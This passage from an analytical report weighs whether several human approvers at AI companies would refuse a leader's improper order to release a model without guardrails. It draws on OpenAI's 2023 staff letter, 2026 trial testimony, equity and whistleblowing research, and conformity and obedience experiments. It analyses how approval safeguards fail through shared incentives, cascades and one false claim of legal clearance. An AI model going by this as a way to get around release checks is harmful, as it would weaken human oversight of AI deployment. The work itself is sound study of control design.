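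Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, also signed. She told the jury she did so only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. She understood at the time that his return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). Campbell was not inclined to follow a powerful chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reports that she later belonged to a team at OpenAI that worried about "concentrations of power" in AI, and that she left when the company dissolved it.

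Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing the letter as Campbell and Murati. According to Fortune (2026), he confirmed that he had written to the board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

These accounts deserve some caution, because all three witnesses were looking back over more than two years, and saving a company is a more flattering motive than protecting one's shares. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and it helped their case if the letter looked like something other than a vote of confidence in Altman. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman a învins în procesul cu Elon Musk* reports that OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, reminded the court that the vast majority of employees had signed for his reinstatement. Some people at OpenAI also trusted Altman. Joshua Achiam, who still works there, testified that he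 felt Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings.

The court decided Musk's case on timing and made no finding on whether Altman had deceived his board, so the verdict did not settle which of these descriptions was right. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory and that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

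### The case for the signers

Given what they could see that weekend, the employees who signed the letter had good reasons to resist, so signing it was not a failure of judgment.

The signers had watched a board remove the head of their company without notice and without giving evidence to them or to the executives who asked for it. Toner's testimony, as reported by Field and Lopatto, supports the complaint about process. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, had not pulled their personnel files, and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer. Even Shear, whom the board had appointed, wrote that it had handled the process and the communications "very badly". The signers also alleged that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. An employee who believed in that mission could reasonably think the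 opposite, especially if the same people would then likely build the same technology inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

The signers demanded new independent directors along with Altman's return, so they were not asking to be free of oversight. They made the demand publicly and threatened to resign, which every employee has the right to do. Separation of duties depends on approvers who will not act on a superior's word alone. Almost all of OpenAI's staff refused to accept a decision by the board, the organization's highest authority, because the board would not give its reasons. One could take this as evidence against the third premise, since staff who would stand up to a board over an unexplained dismissal might also stand up to a chief executive over an unexplained request for a model without guardrails.

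This reading has two difficulties. First, if the signers had mainly wanted to hear the reasons, one would expect them to have demanded those first. Shear promised on the Monday to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days, but the letter's supporters kept collecting signatures for immediate reinstatement. In their defence, 30 days is a long time for a company whose rivals are recruiting its researchers, and Murati's fear of a collapse was not absurd. Second, the refusal was easy in that it matched the staff's financial interest, their managers' wishes and their colleagues' opinion, whereas refusing a popular chief executive would go against all three.

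Later evidence shows how much the staff had to guess, though not that they chose wrongly. Murati testified that Altman kept up the same habits after his return. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced, and during 2024 OpenAI dissolved both of its long-term safety teams. But nobody knows what would have happened to safety work at a Microsoft subsidiary assembled in a week, which was the alternative Campbell had tried to avoid.

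### From a letter to an improper order

The letter shows that a staff can act together quickly and defeat a formal overseer. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Three of the four directors who did so came from outside the company, but they could not make the decision last, because a board cannot run an AI company with 23 employees. The formal rule gave the staff no part in choosing the leader, but in practice their willingness to keep working was one of the permissions the dismissal required, and they withheld it. The overseer's independence was not enough when its decision needed the cooperation of people who were not independent of the leader.

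The letter shows much less clearly whether employees would go along with an improper order. They could have signed for at least five reasons: loyalty to Altman, money, fear that the company would collapse, distrust of the board, and pressure from colleagues. Most signers probably had more than one. Not all of these reasons would apply if Altman, or any other leader, asked an approver for something forbidden.

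Loyalty is the motive that would carry over most directly, but the signers' own explanations support it least. Many employees did show loyalty publicly by posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several of them with heart emojis. But Murati, Campbell, Sutskever and the employees who spoke to Business Insider all gave some other reason. They are a small group and not a random sample, since a lawyer trying to discredit Altman, or a reporter looking for the story behind a show of unity, will seek out people who give other reasons.

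Distrust of the board would hardly carry over. An approver who thinks the directors bungled a dismissal has no reason, on that account, to give the chief executive a model without guardrails. Fear of collapse might carry over, if the leader said the company would fail without the forbidden step, and so might concern about money. Both motives would usually be weaker than in November 2023, when a single decision threatened the company and everybody's shares at once. Turning down one request does not normally put an $86 billion valuation at risk. Exposing the leader publicly might well do so, and the financial motive may therefore deter approvers from reporting more than from refusing.

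Peer pressure depends on who is watching. The letter was a public list of hundreds of names, whereas only three people may know about an improper order. The person asked to approve that order has no large group of colleagues to follow, but he would also be more exposed if he refused.

Signing the letter was also a different act from releasing a dangerous model against the rules. Signing was lawful, and if the board had won, the signers would have faced only the displeasure of a board that could not do without them. Someone who releases such a model may lose his career or face prosecution, and he cannot tell himself that the whole company did it with him. Nothing that happened that week tested whether anyone at OpenAI would take that risk. No director or witness claimed that the signers had agreed to conceal anything or to break a law.

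A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much an observer should infer from the letter. Suppose she initially thinks OpenAI's staff are equally likely to mostly go along with an improper order or mostly refuse it. Suppose also that a near-unanimous letter had a 90% chance of appearing if the staff were compliant, and still a 60% chance if they were not, because the tender offer, the fear of collapse and the unexplained firing would often have produced it anyway. After seeing the letter, she should raise her probability that the staff are compliant from 50% to 60%. She should raise it much further only if she believes that staff who take the rules seriously would rarely have signed, and Campbell's testimony is a reason to doubt that.

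A single event also cannot show how often the staff would side with the leader, which was the number that mattered most in the model of the five approvers. A 97% turnout would be equally unsurprising if each employee had independently been 97% likely to sign, or if most had been lukewarm about Altman in general and a rare combination of events had swung them all at once. The evidence on how they came to sign favours the second explanation, because they faced the same loss and the same silence from the board, and could read the same growing list. But that evidence comes from one weekend, and there are no similar weekends to compare it with.

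The letter can still illustrate what would happen if employees split over an improper order in the same proportions as they split over Altman. If five approvers were drawn at random from the 770 employees, there would be an 86% chance that all five were signers, so a check that relies on having a dissenter among a few approvers would usually fail. Relying on somebody to speak up would work better, at least for a secret that spreads widely, because a random group of 200 employees would include about six of the 23 who did not sign.

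A leader who chose the panel would do better than chance, and a list like this could help him choose. It would be more useful for deciding whom to leave out than for finding his most devoted supporters. It would identify those supporters poorly, because Sutskever signed three days after he had voted to remove Altman.

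## Shared equity and pay

In November 2023, a pending share sale gave almost everyone at OpenAI the same financial incentive at the same time. Equity (shares, options or similar rights whose value depends on the company's) also influences approvers when no sale is pending. It determines how much money each would lose by refusing or reporting an improper order. Because they all hold equity in the same company, much of that loss would fall on all of them at once.

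### How equity ties approvers together

Employees usually earn a grant of equity in portions, often over four years, and each portion "vests" once the employee has worked long enough. An employee who leaves normally keeps her vested shares but loses the rest. A leader who can dismiss an approver can therefore take away money that the approver may already have planned to spend.

Many grants are options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. If a share is worth $30 and the exercise price is $20, the option offers a profit of $10. If the share price then falls 10%, to $27, the profit falls 30%, to $7.

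Staff of a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange. They usually wait for a tender offer, and the company decides when to hold one, at what price, and who may take part. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought back shares in 2025, only current and former staff with at least two years' service could take part. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Such rules can have ordinary business reasons, but they leave an employee whose wealth is all in unsold shares dependent on the people who set the terms of the next sale.

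Exposing wrongdoing can also lower the share price. Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shivaram Rajgopal studied 81 companies after press reports of a whistleblower's allegations of financial misconduct. Over the five days around the reports, the companies' shares returned 2.84% less than those of other firms, and 7.3% less where the allegation concerned manipulated earnings, the University of Georgia reports. Those figures are a poor guide to how far an AI company's shares would fall if its leader had misused a model. But while an approver who loses her job for reporting bears that loss alone, a falling share price costs every employee who owns shares money, including colleagues who never heard of the order.

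### One employee's calculation

In a hypothetical example, an engineer holds equity worth $3 million, of which $1 million has vested. She learns that the chief executive has obtained a model without guardrails for a forbidden purpose. If she reports it, the share price will fall by 10%, and she has a 50% chance of losing her job and her unvested shares. She loses $300,000 if she keeps the job and $2.1 million if she doesn't, so reporting costs her $1.2 million on average.

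She could also lose money by staying silent, because the scheme may come out later, after it has done more damage. If the shares then fell by 60%, she would lose $1.8 million. On money alone, she should report only if the chance of later exposure is above 1.2/1.8, or two thirds. A colleague whose $3 million has all vested would lose only $300,000 by reporting, so his threshold is one in six.

More generally, let p be the chance of later exposure, D the fall in the share price if that happens, d the smaller fall after an early report, f the chance that the company dismisses the person who reports, and u the unvested fraction of her equity. Leaving salary aside, reporting costs her less than silence when

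p × D > d + f × (1 − d) × u

The total value of her equity does not affect the two-thirds threshold, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. It does matter when she weighs money against her conscience. If the chance of later exposure is 30%, silence costs her $540,000 on average, so reporting leaves her $660,000 worse off than silence. With ten times the equity, reporting would leave her $6.6 million worse off.

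Refusing quietly costs less because the share price does not change. If there is a 20% chance that the chief executive would dismiss her for refusing, her expected loss is $400,000 in unvested shares, while her fully vested colleague would lose no equity.

Three of the quantities in the formula, p, D and d, depend on the scheme and the company, so they are the same for every approver. A change in any of them can move the whole panel from reporting to silence, so equity can act as a common cause even among approvers who have never discussed it. The unvested fraction differs between approvers, and a panel whose members are at different stages of vesting is less likely to move all at once.

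### Options and silence at misreporting companies

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied whether equity keeps staff quiet by examining the options that companies that misstated their accounts gave to employees below the top executives. It identified these companies through shareholder class-action lawsuits between 1996 and 2011. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies and covered 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The paper compared the misreporting companies with the other companies in a database of executive pay.

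Posner (2016) summarizes the results, with the options granted expressed as a percentage of all the company's shares. The misreporting companies granted an average of 2.49% while the violation lasted, compared with 1.62% for the comparison group. The differences among the misreporting companies bear more directly on silence. Those where nobody blew the whistle had granted 2.44%, which is 78% more than the 1.37% at those where an employee did. The options that employees already held differed by about as much, at 6.14% and 3.47%.

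Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to keep quiet. They call their evidence circumstantial because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) agrees, finds the evidence puzzling in several respects and asks for research that could rule out other explanations.

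The misreporting companies were already granting 2.17% before the violations began, so almost two thirds of the gap between them and the comparison group existed before there was anything to hide. They may have granted more options because they were growing fast and short of cash. The comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower has a similar weakness. A large company has more people who could report, and its option grants are probably smaller in relation to its shares, so size alone could produce some of the difference. But the true effect could also be larger than the measured one, because a company whose staff kept the secret for good would never have entered the sample.

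The effect of stock options on a chain of approvers matters more than management's reasons for granting them. Options that make approvers reluctant to speak up are a problem even if the company granted them only to attract good engineers.

### Evidence for and against

Later work on options partly supports Call and colleagues. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that when ordinary staff received more options, companies did more to make their results look better, for example by giving customers overly generous credit. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker where the board was more independent. This finding too is a correlation, and it is more about taking part in misconduct than reporting it.

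An experiment avoids some of these difficulties. For their draft paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received stock options, mostly managers and executives. Each read about a manager, paid mainly in options, who discovers that a superior is inflating the company's profits. The researchers varied whether the manager's first options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the share price was above or below the exercise price. Participants rated how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, on a scale from 1 to 7.

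Participants with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, averaging 6.04. Option holders overall averaged 5.69, against 5.85 in a comparison group, which was not a statistically significant difference. These results are only moderate evidence against the simple claim that options silence people, for three reasons. In the comparison group, 57% said they had held options at some time. The anonymous hotline removed most of the danger of dismissal, which accounts for three quarters of the engineer's expected loss in the example above. About half of the option holders who answered a further question said they would sell their shares on discovering the fraud, which would let them avoid the loss when it was exposed.

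*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) examined shares that the holder cannot sell until they vest. When vesting was further away, people were more willing to report at public companies but less willing at private ones. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found that such shares encouraged reporting when a large reward was on offer and could discourage it otherwise.

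The clearest evidence on the other side comes from China, where companies introduced share ownership plans for staff at different times. *Do Non-Executive Employees Matter in Curbing Corporate Financial Fraud* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) compared how fraud changed at companies with and without a plan, and found that the plans significantly reduced it. The effect came from ownership by ordinary staff, not executives, and worked through closer monitoring. *Keeping them honest?*, a paper on broad-based employee ownership, likewise argues that staff who own shares watch one another more closely.

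The effect of equity may depend on whether the holder would still own the shares when the fraud came out, which would reconcile these findings. An option holder gains from an inflated price if she can sell in time, and the most she can lose is the option. Someone who will own shares for years bears the full loss if the price collapses, so she has a reason to prevent the fraud. But all these studies concern false accounts or similar financial misconduct, and none tested how equity affects staff's response when a chief executive asks for something dangerous that might make the company more valuable.

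### The 2024 exit agreements

Vesting usually gives employees some independence, because they keep their vested equity if they are dismissed. OpenAI's exit agreements weakened that protection. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024) that the agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, according to a later Vox report quoted by mhlakhani (2024).

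If the engineer in the example worked under such terms, dismissal could cost her the whole $3 million unless she kept quiet. Her average loss from reporting would rise from $1.2 million to $1.65 million, and the chance of later exposure would have to exceed 92% before reporting left her better off financially. The secrecy clause also kept employees from learning of the terms from former colleagues who obeyed them.

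Altman replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which he wrote that the clause should never have been in any document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." The clause may still have worked even if nobody lost any shares, because people may have complied for fear of losing them.

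Four days later Vox published documents that made the claim of ignorance harder to believe. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity very wide powers over that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice-president for people, had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. A signature does not prove that someone read every clause. Altman's defence is more plausible than Kwon's would be, because Altman signed papers setting up a company, not letters to departing staff.

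Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left without accepting the additional confidentiality obligations. Under the terms as written, he was risking shares he had already earned. But he had already decided to leave, so he had no job or unvested shares to protect, unlike an approver who still works at the company.

After the Vox reports, OpenAI said it was contacting former employees to release them from their non-disparagement obligations, and that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity. The promise did not cover unvested equity, which employees ordinarily forfeit when they leave.

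### Staff shares in late 2026

OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Until then, staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In the latest offer, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors, as Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reported. Walter (2026) notes in *OpenAI-Aktie* that former employees could also sell.

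IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes Anthropic's last large private sale, held in April 2026, based on the company's prospectus. In November the company went public on Nasdaq, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share.

| Sale | Amount open to staff | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | Company valued at $157 billion |
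| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at $500 billion |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion (staff and other selected holders) | $25.91 a share |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Up to 10% of each person's holdings on the first day | $83 a share |

Early sellers at both companies have missed large gains. Anthropic's offering price was more than three times what sellers received in April. OpenAI raised new money in November at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), nearly 50% higher than in the summer sale. Staff who have seen this happen have reason to keep their shares, which leaves them financially exposed to the company.

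*Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, in The Business Times, reports from the filing that Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion, or 39%, depended on people staying. The average exercise price was $2.91, so at $83 a share the options rise and fall in value almost exactly as the shares do. The research firm Sacra estimates from a model that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity, but the filing does not show how much each person owns.

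After the first day, staff may sell another 35% of their holdings once Anthropic publishes its annual results in early 2027. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum, and that companies have usually imposed such plans only on senior people. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also makes it harder for an employee who discovers a scheme to sell her shares before anyone exposes it, whether or not she means to report it.

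### When equity favours refusal

Refusing is less of a financial risk for approvers who have already sold shares. An approver with $5 million in savings may care much less about another $2 million than one who has only her salary, and at Anthropic even a tenth of a large holding could secure a family's future. This argument applies best to long-serving staff. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff at that point had joined within the previous 21 months. None of them would have been eligible to sell under the two-year rule of the 2025 buyback. Early staff are the most likely to be financially secure, but they have also worked with the founders longest and may be the most attached to them, so a company that wants financially secure approvers may end up choosing loyal ones.

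Equity can also give a shareholder a reason to stop a scheme before it becomes a scandal. This holds only if exposure is likely, delay would make the damage much worse, she cannot sell her shares before the scheme is exposed, and she can report it without losing her unvested shares. If exposure is unlikely and success would make the company far more valuable, the same shares give her a reason to help with the scheme.

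Employees who own shares benefit when the company's value rises, and they benefit from their leader keeping the job only as far as that value depends on the leader. In November 2023 the two interests were hard to separate, because the pending share sale seemed to depend on Altman. They conflict when an order serves the leader at the company's expense. Employees with shares may gain by obeying a chief executive who tells them to skip a required safety test so that a product can beat a rival's. They gain little if he succeeds in having a secret loyalty built into the model, and customers may leave when they find out.

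If the leader seems irreplaceable, staff who own shares have less financial reason to expose even the second kind of order, because the share price might fall if the company lost him. An approver who expects that, and whose own shares have all vested, would do best financially to refuse and tell nobody. She would stay out of the scheme, but the leader could still ask somebody else.

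## Conformity, obedience and shared information

Approvers who own no shares in the company and feel no loyalty to its leader may still all sign an improper order. They may copy one another, obey the leader because she is in charge, or all believe the same false statement. Psychologists have studied copying and obedience in laboratories since the 1950s. A possible example of shared false information comes from OpenAI, and two witnesses described it under oath in 2026.

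### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment in which a group of seven to nine male students looked at two cards, one showing a single line and the other showing three. Each student said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn.

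In Asch's line-matching task, people working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a majority giving wrong answers sided with it in 36.8% of their answers, although about a quarter never did. Some told him afterwards that they had thought the majority must be right, while others said they knew it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

Participants rarely yielded to one opponent, but they were wrong 13.6% of the time against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities added little to the error rate. If sign-offs worked the same way, the fourth approver in a chain would face nearly as much pressure as any later approver.

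When one other person gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when that person chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice. When an ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose steeply again.

The effect of an ally is less useful to a company if every approver must sign, because a single refusal then blocks the order anyway. The approver who needs help has seen only signatures, like a participant without an ally. A colleague's refusal can help him only if he hears of it, for instance when the leader replaces the colleague and tries again.

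Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's line task. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in collectivist cultures. In the American studies, people also conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, and less when the majority consisted of outsiders. The last two findings are not reassuring for a company, because an improper order is usually much harder to recognize than a difference in line length, and the other approvers are colleagues.

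Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, each of whom faced five confederates. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's result. Paying them for correct answers lowered the figure to 25%, removing only about a quarter of the errors. When asked for opinions on political statements, participants conformed 38% of the time. Approvers seldom have a financial incentive to be accurate, since a company pays them the same salary whether or not the orders they sign are proper, and a leader can reward agreement more than accuracy.

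### When everyone else looks calm

Copying can also produce outward agreement when most members of a group privately doubt something but each thinks the others accept it. This is called pluralistic ignorance. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Prentice and Miller found an example at Princeton, where students were, on average, less comfortable with the university's drinking habits than they believed the average student to be.

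The effect can be large even when people might be in danger. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. If three people acted independently at that rate, somebody would report the smoke in 98% of groups. Somebody did so in only three of the eight groups of three (38%). Latané and Darley attributed this to each student hiding his own alarm and taking the calm of the other two as a sign that nothing was wrong. Eight groups is a small sample, but it provides measured evidence of the problem that the earlier calculations illustrated with invented numbers.

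Approvers have difficulty noticing each other's doubts. A colleague's signature looks the same whether he signed willingly or with serious misgivings, and the form usually has no place to record reservations.

### A cascade of sign-offs

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much can depend on one person when people watch each other. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he joins in. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

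Suppose five people must sign the release of a guardrail-free model, one after another, and each can see the earlier signatures. Their thresholds, meaning the number of earlier signatures each needs to see before signing, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the first would sign without seeing another signature, but if the leader asks them in that order, each sees enough signatures and all five sign. If the second person needed two signatures instead of one, he would refuse and the release would be blocked.

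With these thresholds, only one order of asking produces five signatures. If the company set the order at random and each person were asked once, the leader would succeed one time in 120. If she sets the order herself and knows each person's threshold, she always succeeds. Some of the employees who signed the OpenAI letter late in the day may have had high thresholds.

Following earlier signatures can also be reasonable. Suppose that proper and improper orders are equally common, that each approver's review is right 70% of the time, and that each signs if he thinks the order is more likely proper than not. The first approver relies on his own review. If he signs and the second approver's review finds a problem, the evidence is evenly balanced, and I assume she then follows her own review and refuses. If both sign, the third approver knows that both of their reviews found the order proper.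 Even if his own review finds a problem, the order is still 70% likely to be proper, so he signs. The fourth and fifth approvers reason the same way, so their reviews do not affect the outcome either.

An improper order therefore gets all five signatures whenever the first two reviews are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Economists call this an information cascade. If the approvers could not see each other's decisions and followed their own reviews, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A cascade can happen even when every approver is careful and willing to refuse, and a sixth signature would not make it less likely. Secret or simultaneous voting would prevent it.

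### Obeying the person in charge

People can obey a superior even when they have no colleagues to copy. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they believed was research on learning. An experimenter told each man to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were not real. When a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four increasingly firm prompts. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

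In one of the many variations described in Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974), three people shared the work of giving shocks, and two of them were actors. The first actor refused to continue after 150 volts and the second after 210, which left the participant to carry on alone. Only four of 40 participants (10%) continued to the end.

In another variation, the participant did a subsidiary task that the experiment required, while an actor worked the shock switch. Of the 40 participants, 37 (92.5%) stayed until the end.

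That number should worry anyone who designs split duties, because splitting a task makes nearly everybody a helper. When a security approver and an engineer release a model without guardrails, neither of them uses it to harm anyone, and each may think the other, or the chief executive, is responsible.

Milgram's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this weakens the safeguard. If two people had to cooperate, decided independently, and were each as ready to refuse as a man acting alone, both would obey 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). If one of them had only a subsidiary task, both would obey 60% of the time (0.925 × 0.65), only five percentage points below the 65% for one person alone.

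This estimate may be too pessimistic. The actor at the switch obeyed without protest, so participants with the subsidiary task had both an obedient colleague to imitate and a smaller share of the responsibility. Milgram's comparison does not separate these influences. Kilham and Mann (1974) compared the roles more directly in an Australian experiment, *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles*. Of the participants who only passed on the experimenter's orders, 54% obeyed to the end, against 28% of those who gave the shocks. Two independent people with those rates would both obey 15% of the time. That is about half the rate for one person who gives the shocks, so splitting the task would still help, but it is about twice what the rate would be if the person who passed on orders were equally ready to refuse.

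Participants also obeyed less when the learner was closer or the experimenter was farther away. When the learner sat in the same room, 16 of 40 participants obeyed fully, and when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, nine of 40 did. An approver at an AI company will probably never meet the people whom a misused model might harm, which makes it easier to go along. But he may get the request as a message, and it is easier to refuse when the chief executive isn't standing beside him.

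### Objections to Milgram's evidence

Critics have long attacked the ethics and validity of these experiments. Milgram deceived his participants and caused many of them severe distress, so nobody can now repeat the full procedure. Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that many participants had probably seen through the deception, in which case they were playing along with a scientist and not hurting anybody. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished test from Milgram's archive in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) and found that people who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop.

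The archive also contains recordings in which the experimenter departs from his script and argues at length with reluctant participants. Milgram did not publish one variation, in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant and only three of 20 people obeyed fully.

Partial replications suggest that Milgram's basic finding was not limited to the early 1960s. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped the procedure at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. 70% of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a similar shortened procedure and found that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten buttons. These studies avoid the worst distress, but they cannot show how many people would have gone to 450 volts.

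Burger also tested whether people would be more likely to refuse after seeing a peer refuse. An actor stopped at 90 volts, and the participant then took over. Of 30 participants, 63% were still ready to go past 150 volts, which was not significantly lower than without the refusal. Milgram's participants had seen two people refuse at higher voltages. One early refusal may not be enough to make others refuse, so Asch's result with a single ally does not necessarily apply to orders from a superior.

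"Obedience" may also be the wrong name for what Milgram observed. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found that the experimenter's prompts were less effective the more they sounded like orders, and that no participant continued after being told they had no other choice. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants carried on because they identified with the scientific purpose. If they are right, a chief executive who explains that the company's mission depends on this release is more dangerous than one who just gives orders, and the staff who care most about the mission may be the easiest to persuade.

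### The disputed safety-board clearance

An approver who would resist both colleagues and superiors can still sign if somebody tells him the order is proper. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

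Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026). An earlier Windows Central article described a screenshot, supposedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which the claim concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. The article added that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed it.

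McCauley, the former director, also testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department about GPT-4 Turbo. According to a Business Insider report reposted by Sarkariforms, she said he did this before a launch in India. That detail may belong to a different dispute, since *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee, and says Altman did not mention the test to the board. The same summary says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

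*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes Toner's testimony that the directors had worried about Altman "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

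Altman testified on 12 May 2026 to defend himself against Musk's accusations (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited what Murati and McCauley had said and asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief calling Molo's allegations unsubstantiated, Tech Brew reports. The court never decided what Altman had said about the clearance or whether he believed it.

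The witnesses may be biased, since Murati now runs a competing AI company and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman. But Murati had wanted Altman to stay, so her account is harder to attribute to a grudge. Altman may still have misunderstood a lawyer, though that mistake would have misled an approver as much as a lie.

### Many approvers, one source

Suppose five conscientious people must approve a model's release. Each would refuse if the model had skipped a required safety review without permission. The chief executive tells all five that the lawyers have granted an exemption, and nobody asks the lawyers. If her statement is false, all five are wrong to sign. If a false statement of this kind convinces all five 20% of the time and none of them the rest of the time, the chance that all five sign is 20%, the same as with one approver. In the beta-factor model described earlier, this is the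 case where β = 1.

The form may make the order look even better checked by listing the legal department, the safety board and five approvers as separate safeguards. But the lawyers have not examined the order, the board has not met, and each approver is counting on both, so every safeguard depends on one sentence from the person it is supposed to constrain.

The approvers become separate checks again once they ask the lawyers themselves. If each one independently asks 30% of the time, a false statement gets past one approver 70% of the time but past all five only 17% of the time. Adding approvers then helps, provided that each keeps checking as often as he would if he were the only one.

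Requiring five approvers instead of one can make a false statement more likely to get through, because each approver may assume that one of the others has called the lawyers to check it. If a single approver has a 30% chance of checking, a false statement gets past that person 70% of the time. If each of five approvers has only a 5% chance of checking, it gets past all of them 77% of the time. Five approvers are less likely to catch it than one whenever each person's chance of checking falls below about 7%.

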